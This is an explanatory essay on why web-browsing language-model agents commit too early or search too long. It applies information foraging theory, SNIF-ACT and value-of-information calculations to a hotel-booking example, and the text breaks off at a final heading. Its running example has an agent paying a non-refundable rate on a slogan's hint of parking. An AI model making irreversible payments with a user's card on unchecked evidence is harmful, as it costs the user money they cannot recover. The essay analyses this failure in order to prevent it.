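# Information foraging and premature commitment in web-browsing language model agents

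## What a browsing agent does before it commits

A browsing agent is a language model that searches, opens and operates web pages or similar tools in a loop to carry out a user's request. People use such agents to compare products, check facts, book travel and cancel subscriptions. The agent usually gathers evidence first, then acts on it by writing an answer, paying, cancelling or deleting. Research on how people gather evidence is called information foraging, because someone searching the web faces some of the same choices as an animal looking for food, above all where to look next and when to give up on a spot. An agent can act too early. If it pays for a hotel room because of a line in a search result, when the hotel's own page was a click away and might have ruled the room out, it has committed prematurely. Some agents also keep searching long after the results have stopped improving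 their decisions.

### Thought, action, observation

Most current agents use a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At each step the model writes a thought, names an action and receives an observation, and all three go into its context, the text it draws on at the next step. Only the action interacts with anything outside the model. In the first experiments, which used questions about Wikipedia, the agent could only search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. A second experiment used a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the run ended when the agent chose "buy".

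Suppose a user asks for a double room in Ghent on Friday night, with parking, for under €150. The agent might begin like this.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need hotels in Ghent with a double room free on Friday. | Search a booking site for the city and date | A list of 42 hotels |
| 2 | The limit is €150, and parking is a requirement. | Set the price filter and scroll | A hotel at €128, "ideal for drivers", non-refundable |
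| 3 | "Ideal for drivers" suggests parking. | Put the room in the basket | The basket, a payment button and a link to the hotel's details page |

The site has the user's card on file, so the agent can pay for the room with one click. It can also open the details page first, which lists the hotel's facilities. The agent is 80% sure that the hotel has parking. If that confidence is well founded, about one in five hotels with similar listings has no parking. Opening the details page takes a few seconds, but paying for the wrong hotel costs the user a night's rate.

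A working agent of 2026 follows the same loop as this sketch, but with more tools. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that receives a screenshot, the page address and a short note on what its last action changed. It has 13 tools, including ones for clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs. It can end a run successfully only by calling the tool named "done", which gives the user a final response. Screenshots take up a lot of context, so the agent keeps only the latest one, along with everything it has written and all the notes on its actions. By the time it reaches a payment button, most of its evidence is its own earlier remarks about pages it can no longer see. A thought such as "this hotel has parking", written at step 3 on the basis of a slogan, can still be in the context at step 10, when the slogan has gone. The agent relies heavily on its earlier remarks.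 When Yang and colleagues trained a version without access to its past reasoning, success on a set of 300 live-web tasks fell from 65% to 41%.

### The harness and the step budget

A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the tools returned. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a trajectory may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

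The harness is the software that passes the model's actions to the tools and can limit them. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it by four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. (An evaluation harness, which runs agents through test tasks and grades them, is a different piece of software.) The fourth condition is important for irreversible steps. A model may ignore an instruction to read the details page before paying, but a harness can withhold the payment click until the page has been open. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes the rules for when a run may stop among the harness's functions. A hasty payment may therefore result from the harness as well as the model, and Anthropic makes the general point that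 a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and its harness together.

Nearly every harness sets a step budget, a cap on the number of turns in a run. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, having found that more did not help. Yang and colleagues trained their agent with 15 steps and later with 30. These figures are not directly comparable, since a single step in the newer system can include several clicks. Under a budget, each turn an agent spends looking leaves fewer for the rest of the task. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that in WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks, an agent that spends extra turns on checking risks hitting the limit and getting no credit, however sensible the checks were.

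### Outcome reward

Many browsing agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result was right. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) gives the agent 1 or 0 at the end of a task, based on automatic checks for signs of success such as a confirmation message. Yang and colleagues use a second model to judge success or failure from the task, the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. A run that exhausts its steps scores 0 without being judged, and one that breaks down in repeated formatting errors scores −1.

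The training method then compares attempts at the same task. If *R* is the reward of one attempt, its advantage is

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of five attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.8. Every step in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. An attempt that opens the details page before paying and one that pays at once for the same suitable room both score 1, so opening the page earns no credit of its own. It would earn some indirectly if attempts that included it succeeded more often. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether agents trained this way learn to skip checks.

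### Commitments, and how far the user can undo them

A commitment is the step that ends evidence gathering, either a final answer or an action that changes something in the world. *WebOperator* (2025), which describes a search method for web agents, calls an action "terminating" if it ends the search without changing the website, and "destructive" if it alters lasting data, for instance by submitting a form. The label "destructive" is broad, since users can quickly undo many form submissions.

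Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Revisable by Design* that a harness can delete a mistaken conclusion from the agent's context, but the agent's changes to the world may be impossible to repair. They sort actions into those with no effect, those with an exact inverse, those the user can compensate for, and those with no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use a similar scale with five grades, which would apply to a hotel booking roughly as follows.

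| Grade | Criterion | In a hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Opening the details page |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore the exact earlier state | Putting a room in the basket |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Booking a refundable rate |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Paying a non-refundable rate at a hotel that sometimes grants exceptions |
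| R4, irreversible | No recall and no compensation | Paying a non-refundable rate at a hotel that never does |

Waghmare and Sufi count a state as exactly restorable only if the agent has a full record of it, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A refund or an undo button is therefore not enough. A "refundable" booking may stop being refundable at midnight, and the refund does not bring back the cheaper room that someone else took in the meantime. The same action can also be reversible in one setting but not in another. After closing a browser tab, Waghmare and Sufi recovered unsaved text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

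Researchers do not always grade the same action alike. Zhai and colleagues class an email sent to the wrong person as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible, because the recipient has read it. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the grades already in Waghmare and Sufi's own registry, and most of the others were stricter. Reversibility also differs from severity. An action may do serious harm before the user can compensate for it, and some irreversible actions are trivial. *WebGuard* (2025), a project on guardrails for web agents, combines the two in a single risk rating. It classes adding an item to a cart as low-risk and any action with "significant or irreversible" consequences as high-risk.

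A practical distinction between reversible and irreversible actions is more useful than a fine scale for deciding when to stop looking. An action is irreversible if the user cannot undo it, or can undo it only at a substantial cost. Paying the non-refundable rate is irreversible by this definition, and so would be a booking with a cancellation fee of half the price, even though a fee is formally a kind of compensation.

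### Premature commitment and over-search

A commitment is premature if the agent could have looked further, the look was worth the effort, and it could have changed the decision. All three conditions concern the agent's situation when it chose. Suppose the agent in Ghent pays without opening the details page, and the hotel turns out to have a car park. The payment was still premature, because the agent took a one-in-five risk that it could have removed with a click. If the agent instead opens the page, finds parking listed and pays, its decision is sound even if the user arrives to find that the car park closed the day before.

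Paying at 80% is not always premature. If the user regards parking as a small bonus and would take the room without it, information about parking on the details page cannot change the decision. If the site has no details page and nobody at the hotel answers, the agent cannot check either source, but it can still ask the user, and a refundable rate elsewhere may be the better choice.

Scoring by results hides the distinction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite the database tasks in AgentBench, a collection of agent tests, where the grader compares the final table with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looked it up. The result can also affect measures meant to assess the decision itself. *MetaRAG* (2026) defines an under-search error as answering when the evidence was insufficient, or when the agent misused it in a way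 that should have prompted another search, which is close to the definition here. But the model that judges these errors also sees the correct answer, so it may be less likely to mark a guess as an error when the guess was right.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the evidence is sound, either. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) reserve the term premature commitment for early settling that "forecloses useful revision", and they stress that an agent can settle on a wrong answer. They ran one agent ten times on each of 100 questions. It was right every time on 64 questions and wrong every time on 23.

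*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. An agent may act only if each claim behind the act is seen to hold, answered by the user, or disclosed while the user can still undo the act. This rule forbids a payment at 99% confidence as long as nobody has confirmed the parking. The definition in terms of cost would allow it if the next look were slow or expensive enough. Both lead to the same decision about the hotel in Ghent, where looking takes almost no time or money, but they differ when checking is slow or expensive and the remaining doubt is small.

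Over-search, the opposite error, is continuing to search when further results are not worth the time and effort. Once the details page confirms on-site parking, reading forty guest reviews for more mentions of it is over-search, and the last room may sell in the meantime. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by raising the number of searches that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, could make from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then stayed level, while the cost per correct response kept climbing. On questions with no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, more searching made the model worse at declining to answer. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the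 rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%.

Correcting an agent that searches too little can easily make it search too much, and vice versa. Anthropic reports that its team had to test web search both on questions that called for a search and on questions that did not, because an agent tested only on the first kind might end up searching for almost everything.

### Stopping before an answer and stopping before an action

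An agent can stop searching too early before it answers a question or before it does something irreversible, and discussions of hasty agents often conflate the two. Premature answers are much easier to study, since a researcher needs only questions with known answers. But an answer can be hedged and corrected. The agent can write that the hotel probably has parking, and the user can check before relying on it. A payment can't be hedged this way, because an agent that is 80% sure still pays the whole price. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe this as the difference between informational failure, which the user can notice and discard, and operational failure, which persists after the conversation ends.

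The two stopping points can also fall at different steps in the same run. They coincided in the simulated shop of Yao and colleagues, because buying ended the run. But an agent like that of Yang and colleagues could pay at step 4, open the details page at step 5 to write a fuller summary for the user, discover that there is no parking, and call "done" at step 6. Counting everything the agent read before its final answer would include the decisive details page, even though the agent opened it only after paying.

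## Information foraging: how people decide where to look and when to stop

An agent that reads "ideal for drivers" as a sign of parking is doing what people do all day on the web, guessing what lies behind a link from a few words in front of it. In the 1990s Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), set out to explain such guesses with mathematics that biologists had worked out for animals. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, start from the idea that animals adapt so as to take in energy quickly, and suppose that people likewise adapt their searching so as to gain valuable information quickly. The quantity to maximise is a rate,

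*R* = *U* / (*S* + *H*),

where *U* is the value of the information gained, *S* the time spent looking for sources and *H* the time spent using them. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, quote the principle as Pirolli and Card later put it: adaptive systems should evolve towards states that "maximize gains of valuable information per unit cost".

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, develop this into three kinds of model. Patch models cover how long to stay with one cluster of information, diet models cover which items to pursue, and scent models cover how searchers judge an item from the cues they can see before opening it. Pirolli and Card expected people to satisfice, Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough instead of holding out for the best. The optimum in these models describes what a well-adapted searcher would approach if nothing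 else interfered, and people don't need to calculate it.

### Patches and the marginal value theorem

A patch is a cluster of information, such as a website or a page of results, that someone searches before moving on. Pirolli and Card's example was Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted a large document collection into about ten clusters. The titles within a cluster appeared in no particular order, so users found relevant ones at a steady rate and had no reason to leave halfway down the list. If the software put the titles most likely to be relevant first, users would find fewer and fewer relevant ones as they read down, and at some point they would do better to leave.

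The biologist Eric Charnov had located that point in 1976, in what he called the marginal value theorem. To get the highest long-run rate of gain, a forager should leave each patch when the rate of gain there has fallen to the average rate across all patches, with travel time included in the average. If all patches are alike, *g*(*t*) is the total gained after *t* minutes in a patch, and *m* is the number of minutes of travel between patches, the forager's overall rate is

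*R* = *g*(*t*) / (*m* + *t*),

and it peaks at the moment when the slope of *g* equals *R*. On a graph of gain against time, one marks the travel time to the left of the origin and draws the steepest line from that mark that still touches the curve. The slope of the line is the best possible rate, and the point of contact is the time to leave.

Suppose every website on a subject has four useful pages, which yield 8, 4, 2 and 1 units of information and each take a minute to read.

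| Pages read per site | Total gain | Rate with 2 minutes of travel | Rate with 6 minutes of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| 2 | 12 | 12/4 = 3.00 | 12/8 = 1.50 |
| 3 | 14 | 14/5 = 2.80 | 14/9 ≈ 1.56 |
| 4 | 15 | 15/6 = 2.50 | 15/10 = 1.50 |

With two minutes of travel, the searcher does best to leave after two pages, because the third page yields only 2 units in its minute and moving on yields an average of 3 per minute. With six minutes of travel, the best average drops to about 1.56 units per minute, so the third page of the same site is worth reading but the fourth is not. People should therefore read more of each site when it is slow to find another, and less when search engines make the next site easy to reach.

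Putting a site's most informative pages first also shortens the stay. If the site put 12 units of its information on the first page, 2 on the second and 1 on the third, a searcher who spent two minutes on travel and one minute on each page would get 4 units a minute by reading one page (12/3) and 3.5 by reading two (14/4). Leaving a good site early can therefore be efficient.

The rule is hard to apply because the searcher must already know the average rate available elsewhere. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, point out that foraging models of this sort assume perfect knowledge of the environment, while a real searcher has to estimate the average from the pages visited so far. Someone who happens to start on unusually poor sites will underestimate the average and stay too long.

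### Diet: what to ignore

In the diet model, a searcher ranks items by profitability, meaning expected gain divided by handling time, and works down the list. An item belongs in the diet only if its profitability is at least the average rate of gain from the better items alone.

Suppose a hotel's details page gives 6 units of information for a minute's reading, and the searcher takes two minutes on average to find one. Reading only details pages then yields 6/3 = 2 units a minute. A thread of guest reviews gives 2 units for two minutes' reading, or 1 a minute, so the searcher should skip it. Reading one thread along with each details page would lower the average to 8/5 = 1.6. If each details page took eleven minutes to find, reading only those pages would yield 6/12 = 0.5 units a minute, and the reviews would be worth reading.

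Whether review threads are worth reading depends on how easily the searcher can find something better, not on how many threads there are. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which does not become worth reading because more of it arrives. This is an argument against one familiar form of over-search, in which an agent opens the fortieth review because the site has forty.

### Scent: how SNIF-ACT chooses a link

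Both models treat the value of a page as known, but a searcher has to guess it before opening the page. The cues used to guess, such as link text or a snippet, are called information scent. If the right page is five clicks away and the scent is perfect, the searcher visits five pages. If the scent is poor enough that the searcher explores two links on every page, the number can reach 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. Fu and Pirolli note that small losses of scent can therefore make the number of pages visited grow exponentially with distance instead of in proportion to it.

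SNIF-ACT is their computer simulation of a person browsing. It consists of if-then rules within ACT-R, a general framework for modelling human thought, and it calculates scent by what psychologists call spreading activation. Take a user who wants to know about medical treatments for cancer and sees a link with the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". Each word in the link passes some activation to each word in the goal, and passes more if the two words often occur together in ordinary text. The scent of the link is the sum over all the pairs,

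scent = Σ*i* Σ*j* *W* × *S*(*j*, *i*),

where *i* runs over the words of the goal and *j* over the words of the link. *S*(*j*, *i*) is approximately the logarithm of how much more often the two words appear together than they would by chance. Fu and Pirolli estimated it from large collections of documents and not from the people whose behaviour they wanted to predict. *W* is a weight for attention, which decays so that words beyond about the twentieth add almost nothing.

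This sum measures how strongly words are associated, regardless of whether what they say is true. "Ideal for drivers" would score well for a user who wants parking, because "drivers" and "parking" often appear together in text. A link reading "no parking" would probably score even better, because it contains the word itself and the equation is especially sensitive to exact matches. Both scores are useful for deciding where to look, since either link leads to a page that bears on parking. But scent is poor evidence of what the page will say, and the agent in Ghent treats a cue about where to look as if it were a finding about what the page says.

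The first version of SNIF-ACT scored every link on a page before it chose. Fu and Pirolli compared it with four people who each did two tasks. In 91 choices they took the link with the highest scent 19 times and the next highest 15 times, so scent clearly mattered. But they also favoured links near the top of the page, which this version had no way to reproduce. SNIF-ACT 2.0 therefore reads the links one by one, and after each it can read the next, click the best link so far, or go back a page. It keeps a running value *V* for each option:

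- reading on: new *V* = (old *V* + scent of this link) / (1 + *N*)
- clicking: new *V* = (old *V* + best scent so far) / (1 + *k* + *N*)
- going back: *V* = mean scent of previous pages − mean scent of the links read here − cost of going back

*N* is the number of links already read on the page. Fu and Pirolli used a value of 5 for both *k* and the cost of going back. The simulation then picks an option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *V*.

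Their worked example is a page whose links have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, with every later link also at 2, while previous pages averaged 10. With these numbers, the equations give the following values.

| Link being read | Scent | Reading on | Clicking the best link | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10.00 | 1.67 | −5.00 |
| 4th | 4 | 2.25 | 1.27 | −2.00 |
| 5th | 2 | 0.85 | 1.13 | −1.00 |
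| 8th | 2 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 9th | 2 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

After four links, the simulation is more likely to click the first link (about 53%) than to read on (about 40%). After eight, going back is the most likely choice by a small margin. Clicking never gains value in this example. It overtakes reading on only because reading on loses value faster, which is how the equations express the idea that attention takes time. The rule for going back adapts Charnov's by replacing the true average rate with the scent of the pages the searcher has already seen.

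### How well the simulation matched people

Fu and Pirolli tested the second version of their simulation on records of 74 people, 30 using Yahoo's help pages and 44 using PARC's internal website. Each site had eight tasks, such as finding out how to stop spam or where to download an expense report, and participants agreed not to use the search box. After each click, Fu and Pirolli put the simulation back on the path the people had taken, so that both chose from the same pages. They then counted how often the people and the simulation chose each link.

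| Share of variation explained (R²) | Yahoo help | PARC website |
|---|---|---|
| Link choices, SNIF-ACT 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Link choices, SNIF-ACT 1.0 (scent only) | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Link choices, position on the page only | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Going back a page, SNIF-ACT 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

These are good fits for a simulation of something as untidy as browsing, but two of Fu and Pirolli's choices made them look better. They left out the least-visited 30% of pages, where behaviour looked random, and they chose *k* to fit the data. The evidence on when people leave a whole website, rather than a page, is much weaker. In the small first experiment, the average scent dropped just before people left a site, but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.56).

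Of the 22 links that people chose often and the scent-only version did not, 19 came early on the page. Most of the high-scent links that people passed over were near the bottom. People evidently took a reasonable link when they found one and didn't read the rest. This usually served them well, but on four of the PARC tasks no participant reached the right page. SNIF-ACT 2.0 never reached it either, while the older version, which scored every link, reached it in between 7% and 24% of its runs. Those tasks show that satisficing can fail, although the participants lost only some time, which is a small loss compared with a mistaken non-refundable booking.

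### Stopping rules

Psychologists have studied the decision to end a search separately from the decision to leave a page. A stopping rule is the condition under which a searcher ends the search. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, repeated a 2007 study in which Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe asked 115 people to search the web for a television, a map and a job. Both studies use five stopping rules, which would look roughly like this for someone booking the room in Ghent.

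| Rule | The searcher stops when | In Ghent |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list in the searcher's head has an answer | Price, date and parking all have a tick |
| Single criterion | One decisive feature has an answer | Parking has a tick |
| Magnitude threshold | The total amount of information feels sufficient | "I've read enough about this hotel" |
| Difference threshold | New pages no longer add anything | The last three reviews repeated earlier ones |
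| Representational stability | The searcher's overall picture stops changing | The hotel has looked like the best choice for some time |

Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe proposed that people's choice of stopping rule depends on how structured the task is. A decade later, after search technology had changed, Gerhart and Windsor found that people still used much the same rules for structured tasks but different ones than before for poorly structured tasks. People's stopping habits therefore shift with their tools, so designers can't simply copy them into an agent as a fixed trait.

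The results page also affects how far people search. In *How Far Will You Go?*, Wu describes a page's scent by the number of relevant results on the first page and their positions among the irrelevant ones. Wu also measures a personality trait, how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In an experiment with these measures, people who enjoyed such thinking more turned to further pages of results less often than other participants and paid less attention to the lower-ranked results.

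The mental list seems the safest of the five rules for avoiding hasty commitments, because it ties stopping to what the user asked for. It specifies which questions need an answer before the search ends, but not how good each answer has to be. It would therefore still have allowed the Ghent booking, where the agent ticked parking off its list based on a slogan.

### What changes when the searcher is a language model

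People developed these habits because they read links one after another, and each further link takes time. SNIF-ACT 2.0 satisfices for the same reason. A browsing agent, however, receives a whole screen of links at once. *RUNAGENT SUPERBROWSER* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) puts the time for one vision-model call in a system of this kind at three to five seconds, and that call covers everything visible. An agent therefore has much less reason than a person to take the first decent link on a screen, and if it does so anyway, the cause must be something other than reading time.

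Memory, by contrast, is a greater burden for an agent. Everything it has read stays in its context unless the harness removes it, and the model processes that context again at every step. In Mostafa and Saha's comparison run, the context of an agent that kept everything grew by roughly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per step, reaching about 80,000 by step 20. At that pace the agent processes some 220,000 tokens in its first ten steps and 840,000 in its first twenty. Providers can reuse earlier computation to reduce the bill, but in the same run the reusable share fell from about 90% to below 15%. In Charnov's arithmetic, a page takes a minute no matter when one reads it. For an agent with an untrimmed context, the tenth page takes more computation than the first, so foraging principles imply that the agent should give up more quickly as the run goes on.

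Agents have no exact counterpart to fatigue. The people in Fu and Pirolli's data could abandon a task when it frustrated them, whereas an agent can go on in the same manner until the harness stops it. The step budget is a harsher limit than tiredness because it takes effect all at once, and the rate rule can fail near the end of the budget. In the earlier example, successive pages at each site yield 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, and travel between sites takes two minutes. Under the rule, a searcher who has read two pages should leave, since the next page yields less than the average of 3 units per minute. But if only two minutes remain, travel would use up both and bring in nothing, while staying would bring in 3 more units. With three minutes left, leaving is right, because the searcher can reach a new site and collect 8.

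In 1995, Pirolli and Card addressed deadlines using dynamic programming, which finds the best choice for each amount of remaining time, assuming all later choices are also the best ones. Their model fits a browsing agent limited to 15 or 30 steps better than the marginal value theorem does.

A broader objection to the transfer is that people who use generative AI no longer forage. Azzopardi and Roegiest compare the change to the invention of agriculture. Instead of travelling between other people's patches, the user plants a prompt, "grows" the answer with follow-up requests, "weeds" out its errors and harvests the result in a convenient format. Effort shifts from finding information to shaping it. They argue by analogy rather than experiment, but the analogy describes well what the user of a browsing agent does. It fits the agent less well, because the agent still has to look for facts that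 prompting alone cannot produce, such as whether a hotel in Ghent has a car park. The analogy also highlights a new risk, since users who see only the finished answer may find it hard to tell which parts came from a page and which were guesses.

### SuperBrowser: foraging theory as a design

Mostafa and Saha built their agent, SuperBrowser, on the premise that software should browse as people do. They take two ideas from Pirolli and Card. First, when an attempt fails, the harness adds the address and the cause to a list of dead ends, so that the agent won't enter the same bad patch again. Second, the harness keeps only the two latest screenshots. It replaces older ones with a marker but keeps short captions of what they showed, on the theory that people who leave a patch retain only the scent they extracted from it. A separate ledger holds the goal, the last three actions and a set of facts.

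Both are sensible engineering, and the forgetting does limit the problems described above. In one traced shopping task, the context stayed between about 11,000 and 22,000 tokens over twenty steps. In a run of 41 steps it was higher, at 46,000 to 59,000, but again did not keep growing. Neither idea follows from the rate equation, though, which has terms for time and gain but none for memory.

Only one of the paper's formal derivations draws on foraging theory. It concerns the router, which decides whether a request needs a browser or just a text search. The router adds 0.80 to the browser's score if the request contains an action verb, 0.90 if it describes a transaction with a date, and so on; a request for a collection of facts adds 0.70 to the text search's score. In an appendix, Mostafa and Saha present this as an approximation to Pirolli's rule of choosing the option with the highest expected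 utility. They define utility in terms of the chance of success and the time taken, and assume that it is the exponential of a weighted sum of the cues. They then use the router's existing constants as the weights, so the theory was fitted to the design afterwards. The derivation contains no measured success rates or times. Taking exponentials doesn't change which of two scores is higher, so the same derivation would work for any router that adds up points, and it doesn't explain this one's design.

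It is less clear whether the foraging parts help in the rest of the system. Mostafa and Saha begin by calling the analogy with human thinking "load-bearing" and end by describing it as a source of ideas and a mnemonic. They leave to future work the test of removing the foraging parts one at a time and rerunning the tasks. Their headline score, 89.47% success on 66 tasks, can't show whether these parts help because it is for the complete system. The score also doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks (59 would be 89.39%).

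What SuperBrowser leaves out of the theory is the part about stopping. It has no estimate of how much the current site is yielding or how much another might. A planning component reviews progress every four steps, or when the agent signals that it may have finished, and decides whether the task is done. Otherwise the run ends after 50 steps or five minutes. (InForage, a training method, puts foraging ideas into the reward instead.)

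Keeping the scent and discarding the page is an efficient way to navigate a website, but before a payment it brings back the problem of a note, such as "has parking", that the agent still has after the source is gone. SuperBrowser's ledger partly addresses this by tagging each fact with a confidence, a source step and a category, so an agent could in principle distinguish what it observed from what it inferred. The tags help only if something makes the agent check them before it pays.

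### What the rate rule leaves out

SNIF-ACT simulates the path to an answer but has no rule for deciding whether the answer is good enough. In Fu and Pirolli's sample run, a rule named "Finish" ends the search with the note "Target found", but the experimenters had chosen the target page in advance. The human data don't show when people judged an answer good enough either, because participants pressed the same button when they gave up and when they believed they had succeeded. Of the 590 usable sessions, 239 ended without success. An agent choosing a hotel has no preset target page, so it has to decide when it has enough information to pay for a room.

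Charnov's rule does not help with that judgement because it leaves out what a mistake would cost. Suppose the hotel in Ghent offers the same room at two rates, one refundable until Friday and one not. The details page takes equally long to open for either rate and lists the same facts. The numbers in the equation are therefore the same, and a forager who follows the rule will leave the listing at the same moment whether a mistake would cost nothing or €128.

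Pirolli and Card acknowledged in 1995 that the value of information may often lie in how much it improves the outcome of the larger task. When they made the model calculable, however, they told participants to collect relevant documents and counted each as one unit of value, regardless of how it might later be used. The units could reflect the cost of a mistake, so that the details page yields more before a non-refundable payment than before a refundable one. But foraging theory takes the units as given, and setting them this way would require a value-of-information analysis of the decision itself.

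Even with better units, a long-run rate is an odd thing to maximise before a single payment. Leaving a patch early makes sense if the time saved can be used in later patches, where larger gains make up for the small loss. The agent in Ghent has only one room to book. Skipping the details page saves it a few seconds that it can't put to equally good use, at a one-in-five risk of leaving the user with a room they can't use or return.

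## What one more look is worth before an irreversible step

Foraging theory values a page by the information on it, while decision theory values it by what the reader might do differently after reading it. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the second idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) for sampling problems, where a statistician must decide whether more data are worth paying for. Ronald Howard set it out in 1966 as "information value theory". The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the decision-maker learns one more fact first. If nothing the agent could find on the details page would stop it from booking the room in Ghent, opening the page has no value.

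### A decisive look

Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of a state of the world *s*, such as "the hotel has parking", and *U*(*a*, *s*) the result of choosing act *a* in that state. Someone who decides now gets, on average,

*V* = max*a* Σ*s* *P*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*),

which is the expected result of the best single act. Information is perfect if its source is always correct, and Gross, in the lecture *Value of Information*, compares such a source to a clairvoyant. Someone who can consult a clairvoyant picks the best act for each state separately, so the maximum moves inside the sum:

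value of perfect information = Σ*s* *P*(*s*) max*a* *U*(*a*, *s*) − *V*.

The agent in Ghent is 80% sure that the hotel has parking. Suppose that a suitable room is worth €50 more to the user than it costs, that not booking is worth €0, and that opening the details page costs €1 in time and computing. With either rate, a confirmation email will list the hotel's facilities, so the user will soon find out whether it has parking. If it doesn't, the user loses €200 with the non-refundable rate (€128 for the useless room and €72 extra for a late replacement), but only the €5 cancellation fee with the refundable rate.

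| | Non-refundable rate | Refundable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Book now | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0 | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 5 = 39 |
| Don't book | 0 | 0 |
| Open the page, then book only if there is parking | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 39 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 39 |

One more look is worth €40 at the non-refundable rate and €1 at the refundable rate, before subtracting its €1 cost. An agent that books the non-refundable rate without looking gives up €39 of expected value. At the refundable rate it gives up nothing, so on these figures it may as well book at once.

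For a choice like this one, with probability *p* of a gain *G* and otherwise a loss *L*, the value of perfect information is the smaller of *pG* and (1 − *p*)*L*. When the agent would otherwise book, it is (1 − *p*)*L*, the chance of a mistake times its cost. A €1 look is therefore worth taking at the non-refundable rate unless the agent is more than 99.5% sure, but at the refundable rate only if the agent is less than 80% sure. A fixed rule such as "pay once you are 95% sure" would make the agent commit too early at the non-refundable rate and search too long at the refundable one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to such confidence thresholds because someone has to retune them whenever the task or the cost of asking changes.

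### An unreliable look

Most sources are less dependable than a details page. If a look can produce several findings *e*, each of which changes the probabilities without settling the matter, its value is

value of information = Σ*e* *P*(*e*) max*a* Σ*s* *P*(*s* | *e*) *U*(*a*, *s*) − *V*,

where *P*(*s* | *e*) is the probability of *s* after finding *e*. Dong and colleagues subtract the cost of asking from this quantity to decide whether an agent should put a question to its user.

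Suppose the agent reads a guest's review instead of the details page, and guests are right about parking 90% of the time, whether or not the hotel has any. The chance that the hotel has parking and the guest reports it is 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and the chance that it has none but the guest reports it anyway is 2% (0.2 × 0.1). The chance that the guest wrongly reports no parking is 8%, and the chance that the guest correctly reports none is 18%. Each cell in the table gives what booking contributes to the expected result when the guest gives that answer.

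| Guest's answer | Booking, non-refundable | Booking, refundable |
|---|---|---|
| "There is parking" (74%) | 0.72 × 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 32 | 0.72 × 50 − 0.02 × 5 = 35.9 |
| "There is no parking" (26%) | 0.08 × 50 − 0.18 × 200 = −32 | 0.08 × 50 − 0.18 × 5 = 3.1 |
| Total if the agent books regardless | 0 | 39 |
| Total if the agent books only where the figure is positive | 32 | 39 |

At the non-refundable rate, the review is worth €32 before subtracting its cost, because a bad report would stop the agent from booking. At the refundable rate, it is worth nothing, because the agent should book even after a bad report, when the chance of parking is still about 31% and only €5 is at stake. A bad report would change the decision only if the guest were right more than about 97.6% of the time.

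The formula also shows when to stop. If the guest reports parking, the agent's confidence rises from 80% to about 97.3%. At the non-refundable rate, a decisive look is then still worth 0.027 × 200, or about €5.40, which is more than the €1 it costs. If a second guest independently agrees, the remaining doubt is about 0.3% and a decisive look is worth only about €0.60, so any further reading about parking is over-search. The second guest has to know about the parking first-hand, because two reviews that repeat the hotel's slogan are no better evidence than one.

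### Why free information should never hurt

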